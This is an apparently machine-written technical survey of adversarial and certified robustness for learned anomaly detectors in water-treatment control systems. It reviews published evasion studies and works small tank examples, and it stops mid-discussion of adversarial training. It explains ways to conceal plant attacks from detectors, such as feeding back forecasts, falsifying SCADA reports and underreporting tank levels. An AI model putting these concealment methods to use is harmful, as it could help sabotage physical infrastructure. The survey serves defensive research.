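# Certified and adversarial robustness of learned anomaly detectors for industrial control systems

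## How a learned detector scores plant data, and what a robustness guarantee states

An industrial control system is the equipment that runs a physical process such as water treatment, power generation or manufacturing. A learned anomaly detector for such a system is trained on records of normal operation. It computes a number, the anomaly score, for each new stretch of data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Training on normal data alone is practical because a plant produces plenty of it, while recordings of attacks are scarce and hard to make without causing damage.

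An attacker who can alter the reported data can try to do so in a way that keeps the score low. Research on adversarial robustness covers how small such an alteration can be and how to make detectors harder to fool. Research on certified robustness aims to prove, for a given stretch of data, that no alteration below a certain size can change the detector's decision.

### The plant and its data

Sensors in a plant measure quantities such as tank levels, flows and pressures. Actuators, mostly pumps and valves, change these quantities. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers near the equipment, read the sensors and switch the actuators. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects the readings from all the controllers, and a database called a historian stores them. The detector analyzes this collected stream.

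The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), has this layout, with one controller for each of its six stages. In the first stage, a motorised valve lets raw water into a tank, a flow meter measures the inflow, a pump draws water out, and a level sensor measures how much is left. The tank's current level and the flows nearly determine its level at the next moment. A model can learn this kind of regularity from normal data.

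False readings can go to a controller, which then mishandles the process, or to the SCADA system, where they hide what the process is doing. *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated attack that does both. A controller receives a false low level for a tank and keeps two pumps running for 60 hours, until the tank overflows. Meanwhile, a time-varying offset on the level sent to the SCADA system conceals the rise. The false readings sent to the SCADA system are the ones that matter for a detector's robustness.

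### Three kinds of anomaly score

Nearly all detectors first rescale each channel, for example to the range from 0 to 1 over the training data, so that measurements in different units, such as millimetres of water and pH, are comparable. They then score a window, a block of consecutive time steps over all channels. Most scores are computed from residuals, the differences between the reported values and those a model predicts or reconstructs.

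The first kind of score is reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a neural network that a developer trains to reproduce its own input, usually through a narrow middle layer. It reproduces familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, study a detector of this type, which other researchers had proposed for water networks. Its network takes the last few time steps of n readings and returns n reconstructed values for the latest step. With dᵢ for the residual of channel i, the score is the mean squared residual:

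score = (1/n) · (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

Averaging dilutes residuals that are confined to a few channels. With the 82 channels that Erba and colleagues use from one testbed, a residual of 1 in a single channel adds 1/82, about 0.012, to the score. A changed reading enters the formula twice, directly and through the network, where it can shift the reconstructed values of all the other channels. An attacker who alters a few channels must therefore also account for residuals in the unaltered ones.

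Other detectors forecast. The model predicts the next reading from earlier ones, and the residual r(t) is the reported value minus the prediction. A single forecast error is a noisy signal, so many detectors accumulate errors over time, often with the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM. In its simplest form, for one channel, it starts at S(0) = 0 and updates at each step:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − k)

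The constant k is an allowance, which the designer sets a little above the usual size of the error in normal operation. Ordinary errors then pull the sum back to zero, and the score S(t) builds up only when errors stay above k for some time. With k = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 3, a steady error of 0.7, which a rule applied to single steps might ignore, adds 0.2 per step and raises an alarm at the sixteenth step. This accumulation delays detection, and an attacker who holds every error below 0.5 can keep the sum at zero indefinitely. The CUSUM score also depends on the whole residual history, so a falsified reading can affect the score long after it occurs.

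The third family measures distance from a learned region of normal data. These are one-class models, so called because they need examples of only one class. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the training points, and one can write its score as

score(x) = ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

where the xᵢ are training points near or outside the boundary, the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ come from training, and γ sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. The score is negative inside the boundary and positive outside. Simpler members of the family use the distance to the fifth-nearest training point, say, or the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the data normally vary in each direction. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, apply the latter to the residuals of other detectors, so the families mix in practice.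 With μ and C for the mean and covariance of the residual vector r on normal training data, they compute

energy = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (r − μ)

If two uncorrelated residuals have normal standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, a deviation of 0.5 contributes 12.5 to the energy in the first and 0.125 in the second. This makes the score sensitive to small violations of a tight physical relation, and also to small changes by an attacker, in either direction.

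### Setting the threshold

Someone has to choose the score above which the detector raises an alarm, usually without examples of attacks to tune on. The detector that Erba and colleagues study sets this threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the reconstruction error over its training data, so half a percent of the training steps lie above it. With one reading per second, that rate amounts to 432 steps a day, far too many for an operator to check, so the detector averages the score over recent steps before comparing it with the threshold. Erba and colleagues average over 60 seconds on their one-second data and over three steps, or 45 minutes, on their 15-minute data. The measured false-positive rate is 0.01 in both cases.

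A threshold set from training scores may not suit later operation. Shi and colleagues computed their energy for five published detectors on SWaT and set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its training values. If normal operation had stayed the same, about 1% of normal test data would have exceeded the threshold. For four of the detectors, between 78% and 80% did. For the fifth, GeCo, which derives explicit process models from normal data, only 1.3% did. These results show that the choice of model can matter more than the choice of percentile, though they do not identify the physical cause of the shift.

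The threshold also affects robustness. Raising it reduces false alarms, but an attacker then has to lower a real anomaly's score by that much less to avoid detection.

### The public datasets and how well detectors do on them

Most of the evidence comes from three water datasets. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) presents eleven days of continuous recordings from the SWaT testbed. The Water Distribution testbed (WADI), also at SUTD, can take treated water from SWaT. BATADAL, named after the competition that Taormina and colleagues ran, comes from a simulation of C-Town, a medium-sized distribution network.

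| | SWaT | WADI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of data | treatment testbed | distribution testbed | simulated network |
| Sensor and actuator channels | 51 | 123 | 43 |
| Sampling interval | 1 second | 1 second | 1 hour |
| Normal data | 7 days | 14 days | 365 days |
| Data with attacks | 4 days | 2 days | about 6 months and 3 months |
| Number of attacks | 36 or 41 | 15 | 7 and 7 |

Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks in SWaT, while the official dataset page, SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, lists 41. Versions of the dataset also differ in length. The original recording has 946,722 rows, whereas *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) lists 495,000 training and 449,920 test rows, about 1,800 fewer in total. That difference is close to the 30 minutes of tank drainage that SUTD cut from a second version of the normal data. For WADI, the same paper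 lists 784,542 training rows, or roughly nine days of data. According to SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, a later release leaves out periods when the plant was unstable. Attacks make up 12.1% of the test rows in SWaT and 5.8% in WADI.

BATADAL's published attack data already contain concealment, as in the spilling tank above, so measuring the effect of concealment requires data without it. Erba and colleagues simulated the attacks again without concealment, at 15-minute intervals, and their BATADAL figures therefore do not refer to the hourly competition files. The fourteen attacks in those files cover 899 hours altogether, which is a small sample for any claim about attacks in general. WADI, with fifteen attacks, has the same limitation.

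Detectors miss many attacked time steps even when nobody is trying to evade them. Papers commonly report precision, the share of flagged time steps that belong to an attack; recall, the share of attacked steps that the detector flags; and F1, the harmonic mean of the two. Erba and colleagues' detector had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.60 on their version of BATADAL, and a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.68 on WADI. It therefore missed 40% of the attacked steps on BATADAL and 32% on WADI before any concealment.

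Newer models still miss many attacks. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, ran eleven detectors on SWaT and found F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.88, with 14% to 42% of attack samples missed. The test conditions were favourable, because the researchers used labelled attacks to help choose the thresholds and, for ten of the eleven detectors, split the data at random, so neighbouring seconds could land in both training and test sets. Gümüş, Erten and Aydilek (2026), in *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches*, split the data by time instead and got a best F1 of 0.51 on SWaT and 0.62 on BATADAL. The models and the labelling of windows must account for part of the gap between the two studies, because the best detector in Ozbek and colleagues' comparison, at 0.88, was the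 one that kept the data in time order.

*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.615 for its method on WADI, the highest among the methods it compares, and 0.832 on SWaT. The paper attributes the lower WADI score partly to three of the dataset's fifteen attacks, which are injections smaller than one standard deviation of the normal process noise. Robustness methods can only protect detections that the detector already makes, so they do not help if it misses attacks this small.

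### Attacks, and the size of a change

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the data of a real anomaly so that the detector raises no alarm. An anomalous window x has a score s(x) above the threshold τ, and the attacker looks for a change δ such that s(x + δ) ≤ τ. In a false-alarm attack, the attacker alters normal data until its score exceeds τ. False alarms can overwhelm operators, lead to needless shutdowns, and leave the plant with little protection if operators stop believing the detector.

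How well a detector withstands an attack depends greatly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, weights and threshold, and so can compute gradients, the rates at which the score changes with each reading. An adaptive attacker designs the attack with full knowledge of the defence in place. A white-box attacker can also be adaptive, but one who only runs a standard attack written for a different kind of model is not.

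Access to channels is separate from knowledge of the detector, so an attacker who knows everything about the detector may still be able to change only a few readings. Erba and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can read and write every channel, one who can read every channel but write only k, and one who can read and write only those k. The second and third correspond to someone who controls a single substation.

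To compare attacks and defences one needs a measure of how large δ is. Three are in common use:

- The l2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The l-infinity size is the largest single change.
- The l0 size is the number of entries changed. In plant data one usually counts sensors, so a sensor with false readings throughout the window counts once.

A change of (1, −2, 0) to three readings has an l2 size of √5, about 2.24, an l-infinity size of 2 and an l0 size of 2. These sizes can differ much more in longer windows. A one-minute window of SWaT has 60 × 51 = 3,060 entries, and a change of 0.1 to each has an l-infinity size of 0.1 but an l2 size of about 5.5. A radius is close to meaningless without its measure, the window length and the scaling of the channels.

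### Robustness by attack and robustness by proof

For every window and every measure of size, there is a smallest change that flips the detector's decision. Researchers usually cannot compute its size exactly for a neural network, so they bound it from above with attacks and from below with proofs. If an attack succeeds with a change of size 2, the smallest such change is at most 2. A failed attack shows very little, because a better one might succeed. If a proof establishes that no change of size 0.5 or less can flip the decision, the smallest such change is larger than 0.5. The true value then lies between 0.5 and 2, and a wide gap may result from a weak attack or a loose proof.

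A certificate is a statement of the second kind. For a window x that raises an alarm, a certified radius R means:

s(x + δ) > τ for every δ of size at most R

For a window below the threshold, the inequality is reversed, and the certificate guarantees that no change of that size can cause a false alarm. Some methods estimate R by random sampling, so their certificates have a small, stated probability of being wrong. Each certificate applies to only one window and one measure of size. It guarantees that the detector's decision will stay the same under changes up to size R, whether or not that decision is correct. Two fifths of the attacked steps in Erba and colleagues' BATADAL data raised no alarm, and a certificate for such a step would guarantee that the detector still misses the attack under those changes.

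In this field, "guarantee" can also refer to a limit on the false-alarm rate, which is easy to confuse with certification. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems via Conformal Deep Autoencoder* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) combines an autoencoder with conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing thresholds, to obtain a guaranteed false-alarm rate. The basic method sets aside some normal windows that the model did not train on and ranks their scores. With 999 such windows and a target rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If a new normal window is exchangeable with those 999, meaning that all orderings of the 1,000 windows are equally likely, its score has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the model, so it holds even for a poor autoencoder, although a poor one will miss more attacks.

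The conformal guarantee bounds the average false-alarm rate over normal windows, and it holds only if future data resemble past data, a condition that an attacker deliberately breaks. It does not bound evasion or cover normal windows that somebody has altered to cause false alarms. A certificate covers every change within the radius, wherever the data come from, but it does not bound how often alarms occur in ordinary operation, so a plant operator would want both guarantees.

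The assumption that future readings resemble past ones is also the weaker point in practice. Readings one second apart are far from exchangeable, and Shi and colleagues' figures for SWaT show how far normal operation can shift within days. Yuan and Zhang adjust the threshold over time to address this. They claim that this adjustment improves the false-alarm rate in experiments, but offer no proof that it must.

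### A detector with three channels

A very small forecasting detector is enough to work out attacks and certificates by hand. It watches one tank and has three channels, all in the same normalised units: the level now (a), the level one step before (b) and the net inflow during the step (c). The scaling is such that one unit of net inflow raises the level by one unit. The forecast for the present level is therefore b + c, and the residual is

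r = a − b − c

The score is |r|, the absolute value of the residual, and the detector raises an alarm when the score is above the threshold of 1. Sensor noise in normal operation keeps the residual near zero. The anomalous window raises an alarm because its residual is 4, meaning the reported level is four units above what would be expected from the earlier level and the inflow. To evade the detector, an attacker has to change a, b or c so that the residual falls between −1 and 1.

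## Measuring how easily an undefended detector is evaded

An evasion test starts from a window x that contains a real anomaly and raises an alarm. The tester then looks for the smallest change that removes the alarm:

minimise the size of δ, subject to s(x + δ) ≤ τ and x + δ ∈ A

Here A is the set of windows that the attacker can send without revealing the attack. For plant data, three restrictions define A. The attacker can write only to certain channels, so δ is zero on all others. Each altered reading stays within its sensor's normal operating range, since a simple limit check would catch anything outside it. Actuator channels take only valid states, such as on or off for a pump.

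One can also fix what the attacker may change and minimise the score, as Erba and colleagues do with the reconstruction error. The attack succeeds on a window if the lowest score it finds is at or below τ. The first version measures how large a change is needed to evade the detector on one window, while this one gives a success rate over many windows. Most published results report this rate, usually as a drop in recall.

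An attacker cannot take back a reading after sending it, a restriction that attacks on images do not have. An attacker working in real time therefore chooses each false reading with the earlier ones already fixed, but one who can predict the process can plan the whole sequence beforehand.

### The gradient of the reconstruction error

For an autoencoder f, the residual of channel i is dᵢ = xᵢ − fᵢ(x), and the score is the mean of the squared residuals. The chain rule then gives the rate at which the score changes with a reading xⱼ:

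∂s/∂xⱼ = (2/n) · (dⱼ − Σᵢ dᵢ · ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ)

The term dⱼ is the reading's direct effect, and the sum is its effect through the network. If J is the matrix of the derivatives ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, the whole gradient is (2/n)(I − J)ᵀd. When the network reconstructs only the latest time step, as in Erba and colleagues' detector, readings from earlier steps contribute only through the sum.

The indirect effect can outweigh the direct one. For example, if two channels have residuals of 1 and 3, and raising the first reading by one unit raises their reconstructed values by 0.2 and 0.6, the bracket is 1 − (0.2 · 1 + 0.6 · 3) = −1. Raising the first reading therefore lowers the score, even though that reading is already above its reconstructed value.

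To evade a reconstruction-based detector, an attacker has to bring the network's input and output together, and every altered reading changes both. Attacks on image classifiers don't have this difficulty, because the correct label is fixed and the attacker succeeds by making any other label more probable. Erba and colleagues therefore argue that the standard attacks, which work on a classifier's loss function, do not carry over directly. Causing a false alarm is easier than evading detection, because one large inconsistency is enough, whereas evasion requires the readings to agree on all channels at once.

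Forecasting detectors have the same difficulty in a form that can mislead a tester. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) computed gradients that treated the reported values as fixed targets for the forecast, although the attacker alters those values too. In some cases a step along the gradient raised the error, and the best move was in the opposite direction.

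The tank from the previous section shows how this happens. Suppose the residuals at two consecutive steps are 3 and 1, a total squared error of 10. Raising the level reported at the first step by 1 adds 1 to that step's residual and, through the forecast, subtracts 1 from the next. The residuals become 4 and 0, and the total rises to 16. Counting only the effect through the forecast would leave the first residual at 3 and wrongly predict a total of 9. Lowering the level by 1 instead gives residuals of 2 and 2, a total of 8.

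The derivative with both terms has the right sign here. Zizzo and colleagues avoided the problem by using an optimiser that tries several step sizes along each direction before it moves. A tester who uses a simpler optimiser may see the attack fail and wrongly conclude that the detector is robust.

### The smallest evading change for the tank

In the three-channel detector, the residual r = a − b − c is 4 and the threshold is 1, so the attacker has to lower r by at least 3. A change (δa, δb, δc) shifts r by δa − δb − δc, which is the inner product of the change with the gradient (1, −1, −1). The gradient has length √3, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the shift is at most √3 times the l2 norm of the change. Evasion therefore needs a change with an l2 norm of at least 3/√3, about 1.73. The change (−1, 1, 1) has this norm and lowers r by 3.

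The other measures work the same way. The shift is at most three times the largest single change, so the l-infinity size has to be at least 1, and (−1, 1, 1) attains this as well. An attacker who alters only one channel has to move it by 3. For any residual that is linear in the readings with weights w, the smallest evading change is

If a detector raises an alarm when |r| > τ, and its residual r is linear in the input channels with weights w, the smallest input change that clears the alarm is (|r| − τ) / ‖w‖₂ in l2 norm, (|r| − τ) / Σ|wᵢ| in l-infinity norm, and (|r| − τ) / max|wᵢ| when only one channel is changed.

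An attack and a proof give the same number here because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point, so the two numbers usually differ.

Restrictions on the attacker raise these figures. Suppose the reported inflow is 1 and the flow meter never shows more than 3 in normal operation. An attacker who controls only that meter can add at most 2 without leaving the normal range. This lowers the residual to 2, which still triggers the alarm. A constant offset on the level sensor does not change the residual because it shifts a and b equally. If the attacker controls only the level sensor, the smallest change that avoids the alarm is −1.5 on a and +1.5 on b, with an l2 size of 2.12. This requires the attacker to have sent the false value of b one step earlier, when the detector was scoring it as the current level.

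A false alarm costs much less in this detector. Starting from a residual of zero, any l2 size above 1/√3, about 0.58, is enough.

### Concealment against reconstruction-based detectors

Erba and colleagues compared three ways of hiding an attack from their autoencoder on WADI and BATADAL. In a replay attack, the attacker sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier day. A white-box attacker uses the detector's weights and threshold to search for readings that lower the score. The third attacker, who knows only that the detector models normal behaviour, trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal data and sends its output in place of the anomalous readings.

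| Recall of the detector | WADI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| All channels: replay | 0.07 | 0 |
| All channels: white-box search | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| All channels: attacker's autoencoder | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| One controller's channels: replay | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| One controller's channels: white-box search | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| One controller's channels: attacker's autoencoder | 0.36 | 0.34 |

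On WADI, a white-box attacker who controlled only one controller's sensors did nearly as well as one who controlled the whole plant. Manipulating four of the 82 sensors also brought recall down to 0.12, while on BATADAL, manipulating four of 43 brought it down only to 0.35. These sensors are a best case for the attacker, because the researchers picked the ones that the unrestricted attacks had changed most often.

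Replaying old readings hides an attack very well when the attacker controls every channel, but otherwise it often makes the attack easier to detect. Old readings on some channels contradict the true readings on the rest, and the detector responds to the contradiction. Recall rose to 0.94 with 25 of the 43 BATADAL channels replayed and to 0.89 with 30 of the 82 WADI channels replayed, both well above the figures without concealment. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails below about 95% of the channels, but their own results include exceptions. Replaying one controller's channels on BATADAL cut recall from 0.60 to 0.36, and replaying 70 of the 82 WADI channels cut it from 0.68 to 0.55.

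The white-box figures do not show the worst an attacker could do, because the search is a coordinate descent that changes one reading at a time, chooses among values from normal operation, and stops after a fixed number of tries. It uses no gradients, so it can miss solutions that require several readings to change together. The BATADAL results show that it did miss some. With access to every channel, the search left recall at 0.14, while replay with the same access reduced recall to zero.

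Recall is also an ambiguous measure of stealth. A recall of 0.12 could mean that 12% of the attacks remain fully visible, or that every attack still sets off a few alarms, in which case an operator would notice them all.

Keeping the detector secret offers little protection against an attacker who trains an autoencoder. Erba and colleagues trained two other detectors on BATADAL and tested them on the same autoencoder's output. Recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for a detector built on long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network for sequences, and from 0.67 to 0.18 for a convolutional one. The autoencoder took a few milliseconds per time step to compute the false readings. The white-box search averaged 0.6 seconds on WADI, where a new reading arrives every second.

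The same study also ran the detector live on the WADI testbed and repeated five of the dataset's anomalies. The detector caught four of them without concealment, but none when either the white-box search or the trained autoencoder altered all channels. Five anomalies are few, and the attacker had full access, but the test shows that concealment can work in real time on an operating plant.

### Gradient attacks on forecasting detectors

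Zizzo and colleagues set a stricter goal for the attacker, who must avoid raising any alarm during the attack. Their detector is an LSTM that forecasts the next SWaT reading on each channel, adds up each channel's errors over ten seconds, and raises an alarm as soon as any channel's sum passes its threshold. It monitors only flows, levels, pumps and valves, because many of the chemical measurements drift between the training and test data. This leaves 12 continuous channels, or 26 with the actuators.

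The attacker knows the detector completely and can predict how the process will evolve, apart from sensor noise. The attacker can also change a reported value by any amount. The measure of how hard the detector is to evade is the number of sensors and actuators whose reports the attacker has to control, which is an l0 size.

| | Continuous channels only | With actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Channels monitored | 12 | 26 |
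| Attacks detected without concealment (of 34) | 24 | 29 |
| Of these, attacks completely hidden | 23 | 27 |
| Channels altered, on average | 2.87 | 3.74 |

The 34 attacks are the 36 in SWaT, with two pairs of back-to-back attacks merged. Sensor noise that the attacker could not foresee caused all three failures. Replay needed 10.26 of the 26 channels on average and failed on six attacks.

Attackers have to control more channels to hide an attack that sets off alerts on more channels. In the continuous case, attacks that set off alerts on six or more channels required altering 5.63 channels on average, while the others required 1.4. One attack, which drains a tank, set off alerts on four sensors. Falsifying that tank's level sensor alone silenced all four, because the LSTM used that sensor's readings to forecast the other three.

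Two methods produced these results. The simpler one sends the detector's own forecast back to it as the next reading, so the residual on that channel is zero. In the tank example, the attacker would report a as b + c, a change of 4 where 3 would be enough, and the extra unit provides a safety margin. The other method uses gradient-based optimisation over the whole attack and stops slightly below the threshold, which leaves little room for error. Zizzo and colleagues then retrained the detector and tested the old false readings on it. In the continuous case, 18 of the 23 hidden attacks stayed hidden, and only two of those that had used the forecast method were detected. With actuators included, 15 of 27 stayed hidden.

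Assuming that the attacker knows the process is generous. The researchers gave the attacker the recorded data as a forecast and added noise to the defender's copy, but a real attacker's model would also err in other ways. The forecast method, however, needs only the detector and no model of the process.

### Small changes on every channel, and rule checkers

A different kind of attacker changes every channel slightly. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested an LSTM forecaster with CUSUM on SWaT and WADI. They took one step of fixed size along the sign of the gradient, moving each sensor reading by 1% or 10%. The step was meant to lower the forecast error during attacks and raise it at other times, so the test combines evasion with false alarms. In some runs they also switched the reported states of pumps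 and valves.

| Change to the data | SWaT precision | SWaT recall | SWaT accuracy | WADI recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.86 | 89.40% | 0.70 |
| Sensors, 1% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 52.38% | 0.65 |
| Sensors, 10% | 0.65 | 0.58 | 48.78% | 0.67 |
| Sensors 1%, plus actuators | 0.52 | 0.50 | 51.85% | 0.96 |
| Sensors 10%, plus actuators | 0.12 | 0.84 | 28.84% | 0.95 |

The paper's headline result is that accuracy, the share of time steps the detector classifies correctly, fell from 89.40% to 28.84%. Very little of that fall came from evasion, since recall fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. Precision fell to 0.12 because the detector was raising false alarms almost constantly. The best evidence of evasion is that changing the sensor values by 1% reduced recall on SWaT from 0.86 to 0.53. On WADI, the same change hid almost nothing, and altering the actuator values made the attacks easier to detect.

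Adding 10% noise hides no more attacks than adding 1% noise. A single step of fixed size can overshoot, and the labelling also complicates the comparison. Jia and colleagues derive the correct label from the altered data by checking whether any sensor has left its permitted range. Larger noise can push a normal reading out of range, and it is then labelled an attack.

The study is unusual in including a rule checker, a set of fixed conditions that a plant's controllers can enforce alongside a learned detector. SWaT has 23 such rules. One requires the first tank's inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the tank's level falls to 500 mm or below. In the run with 10% noise and altered actuators, the rules caught 88.12% of the adversarial inputs. The LSTM's accuracy recovered to 86.11% on the inputs the rules missed.

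Most of this success came from one rule, about two chemical dosing pumps, which 71.28% of the caught inputs had broken. Seven rules were never triggered. The rules mostly concern actuator states, and the attack had switched actuators by following the gradient, without checking whether the combination made sense. Jia and colleagues then added a genetic algorithm, a search by repeated mutation and selection, to find actuator states that pass the rules. The attacker learned only whether an input passed or failed. This attack lowered accuracy to 39.56% without breaking a rule. Recall was 0.76, so this attack too produced mainly false alarms.

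The 88.12% figure therefore measures how well rules stop an attacker who ignores them. The rules should constrain A, the set of windows the attacker may send, because a test that omits them will count inputs that a real plant would reject. The rules offer much less protection when the attacker changes only sensor readings, since small changes to these rarely violate a rule. The result covers only one testbed because WADI had no rule checker.

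### Attacks through neighbouring sensors

Protecting the most important sensors is a natural response to these results. Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, studied how much this helps. They attacked two detectors built on graph neural networks, which learn links between related sensors and forecast each sensor's readings partly from its neighbours. The attacker tries to change the detector's decision about one protected sensor by altering only a limited number of others.

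Protecting a sensor removes its direct term from the gradient above. Its reading stays true, and the attacker can change only its forecast. This can be enough to evade the detector. In the tank example, adding 3 to the inflow reading c still removes the alarm when the level readings a and b are secure, provided the flow meter's range allows it.

The attack, BETA, uses a method for explaining graph networks to find the sensors with the most influence on the protected one. If there are more of them than the budget permits, it keeps the most central in the graph. It then perturbs their readings by projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps while keeping each change within a set limit. The attacker needs to know the graph but not the detector's weights, since a substitute model can supply the gradients. In an example from SWaT, changes to the readings of a flow meter and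 a chemical analyser caused the detector to miss anomalies in a tank level and report false ones.

Across three datasets, Xaviar and Ardakanian report average falls in F1 of 36.07% to 50.45%. These falls are too small to support their conclusion that protecting a sensor is entirely ineffective if its neighbours remain open to attack, since the detectors kept about half or more of their F1 on average. F1 also combines missed anomalies with false alarms, so it does not show how often the attack hid an anomaly. The study also evaluates only the decision at the protected sensor. One of the two detectors ordinarily bases its alarm on the highest score across all sensors, so the altered neighbours could still trigger an alarm.

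Xaviar and Ardakanian report that projected gradient descent consistently outperformed the single-step attack in later comparisons on multivariate series. The recall of 0.53 that Jia and colleagues reported on SWaT is therefore probably not the lowest that changes of 1% could produce.

### Falsifying the report or the process

An early study, *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019), reached the opposite conclusion, that an attacker can evade detection only by giving up the intended physical effect. Kravchik and Shabtai took 18 SWaT attacks that rely on false sensor readings and searched for versions that would evade their detectors, which were convolutional networks and autoencoders. They suggested that networks that learn under the constraints of physics should be trusted more than others.

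Their attacker knew the detector completely, and the search computed gradients through the whole chain of processing, including the overlapping windows in which each reading appears. The important difference is where the false readings go.

| Study | Who receives the false readings | Limit on the attacker | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erba and colleagues | SCADA system and detector | Chosen channels, values seen in normal operation | Recall |
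| Zizzo and colleagues | Detector | Number of channels | No alarm throughout the attack |
| Jia and colleagues | Controllers and detector | 1% or 10% per sensor, actuators may switch | Accuracy, precision, recall |
| Xaviar and Ardakanian | Central node with the detector | Number of channels, bounded changes, target excluded | F1 at the target |
| Kravchik and Shabtai | Controllers and detector | Sensors only, values in or near the valid range | Evasion with the physical effect intact |

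When only the detector receives the false readings, the attacker can damage the process separately, so the false readings only have to make the process look healthy. When the controller and the detector receive the same reading, it has to cause a harmful control action and still look normal to the detector, and these demands conflict. Jia and colleagues also assume a shared reading, but they did not test whether their altered data would still cause damage, so their results do not contradict the resilience claim.

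Suppose 2 units flow into the tank at every step and an attacker wants it to overflow. The controller stops the pump when the reported level reaches 10. If the controller and detector receive separate reports, the attacker can send the controller a constant level and the detector a level that rises by 2 per step, matching the inflow. The residual is then zero and the pump never stops. If both receive the same report, a constant level gives a residual of −2 and raises an alarm.

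Yet the shared report does not rule out damage. The threshold of 1 allows the attacker to report a rise of 1 per step when the true rise is 2. After ten steps, the reported level is 10 and the true level is 20. Whether the tank overflows depends on its height and on how tight the threshold is. A CUSUM score with an allowance well below 1 would detect the steady error, so the attacker would have to underreport by less at each step. Kravchik and Shabtai's finding is therefore better read as a result about their detectors and those 18 attacks than as a law about physical systems. They acknowledge that other attacks might be easier to conceal and that, with recorded data, they could not test the physical effect of an altered reading.

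Which attacker to assume depends on the plant. Kravchik and Shabtai consider their attacker more realistic because sensors are often spread over a large area, while the controller and its network are in a guarded building. But they also mention a well-known precedent for separate reports, the Stuxnet malware, which attacked centrifuges in Iran. It sent harmful commands to the machines and replayed valid data to the SCADA system. The simulated attacks in BATADAL follow the same pattern.

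A detector that takes its data from the SCADA system or the historian is open to this kind of attack, because an attacker can alter the data after the controller has used them. If the detector reads the same signal as the controller, the attacker faces the conflict that Kravchik and Shabtai describe. Measuring how much damage the attacker can still do in that case requires a simulator or testbed in which the controllers react to the false readings. Recordings are not enough, because the recorded pump actions don't change in response to the level the attacker reports.

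## Training on worst-case perturbations

Adversarial training is the most common way to make an image classifier harder to fool. During training, the developer keeps attacking the model's own training examples and adjusts the weights until the model also handles the attacked versions correctly. Madry, Makelov and colleagues gave the method its usual form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2018 paper on image classifiers. For a model with weights θ and training examples x with labels y, they solve

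min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is, and E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is the loss under the most harmful change of size at most ε to each example. The outer minimum is over the model's weights, so training seeks the weights with the lowest average loss under these changes.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. Under an l-infinity limit, each step moves every entry of δ by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then clips the result to the range from −ε to ε. After K steps, the developer updates the weights once, using x + δ in place of x. With ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as long as usual. Erba and colleagues point out that this kind of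 robustness also depends on the model's capacity.

### Two objectives for a detector

A classifier has examples of every class, and the label determines which changes are harmful. For an anomaly detector, a harmful change raises the score of a normal window or lowers the score of an anomalous one. The full objective therefore has two terms, in which ℓ is any increasing penalty:

- Normal windows: E[ max over δ of ℓ(s(x + δ) − τ) ]
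- Anomalous windows: E[ max over δ of ℓ(τ − s(x + δ)) ]

The loss term for normal windows protects against false-alarm attacks and requires only data that a plant already has, while the term for anomalous windows protects against evasion and requires anomalies. Erba and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adversarial training "does not apply" to these detectors, because the defender has no samples of the class "under attack". This is correct for the anomalous-window term if the defender has neither anomalies nor a substitute for them. The defender can still train on the normal-window term, but using it alone can make evasion easier.

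The tank detector, with its residual a − b − c and threshold of 1, shows why. A change of up to 0.1 on every channel can move the residual by 0.3. To keep every previously quiet window quiet under such changes, the threshold must rise to 1.3. An attacker hiding a residual of 4 then needs to remove 2.7 instead of 3, and the l2 size of the smallest change that evades detection falls from 1.73 to 2.7/√3, or 1.56.

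Requiring the opposite, that every window with a residual above 1 keeps its alarm under the same changes, lowers the threshold to 0.7.

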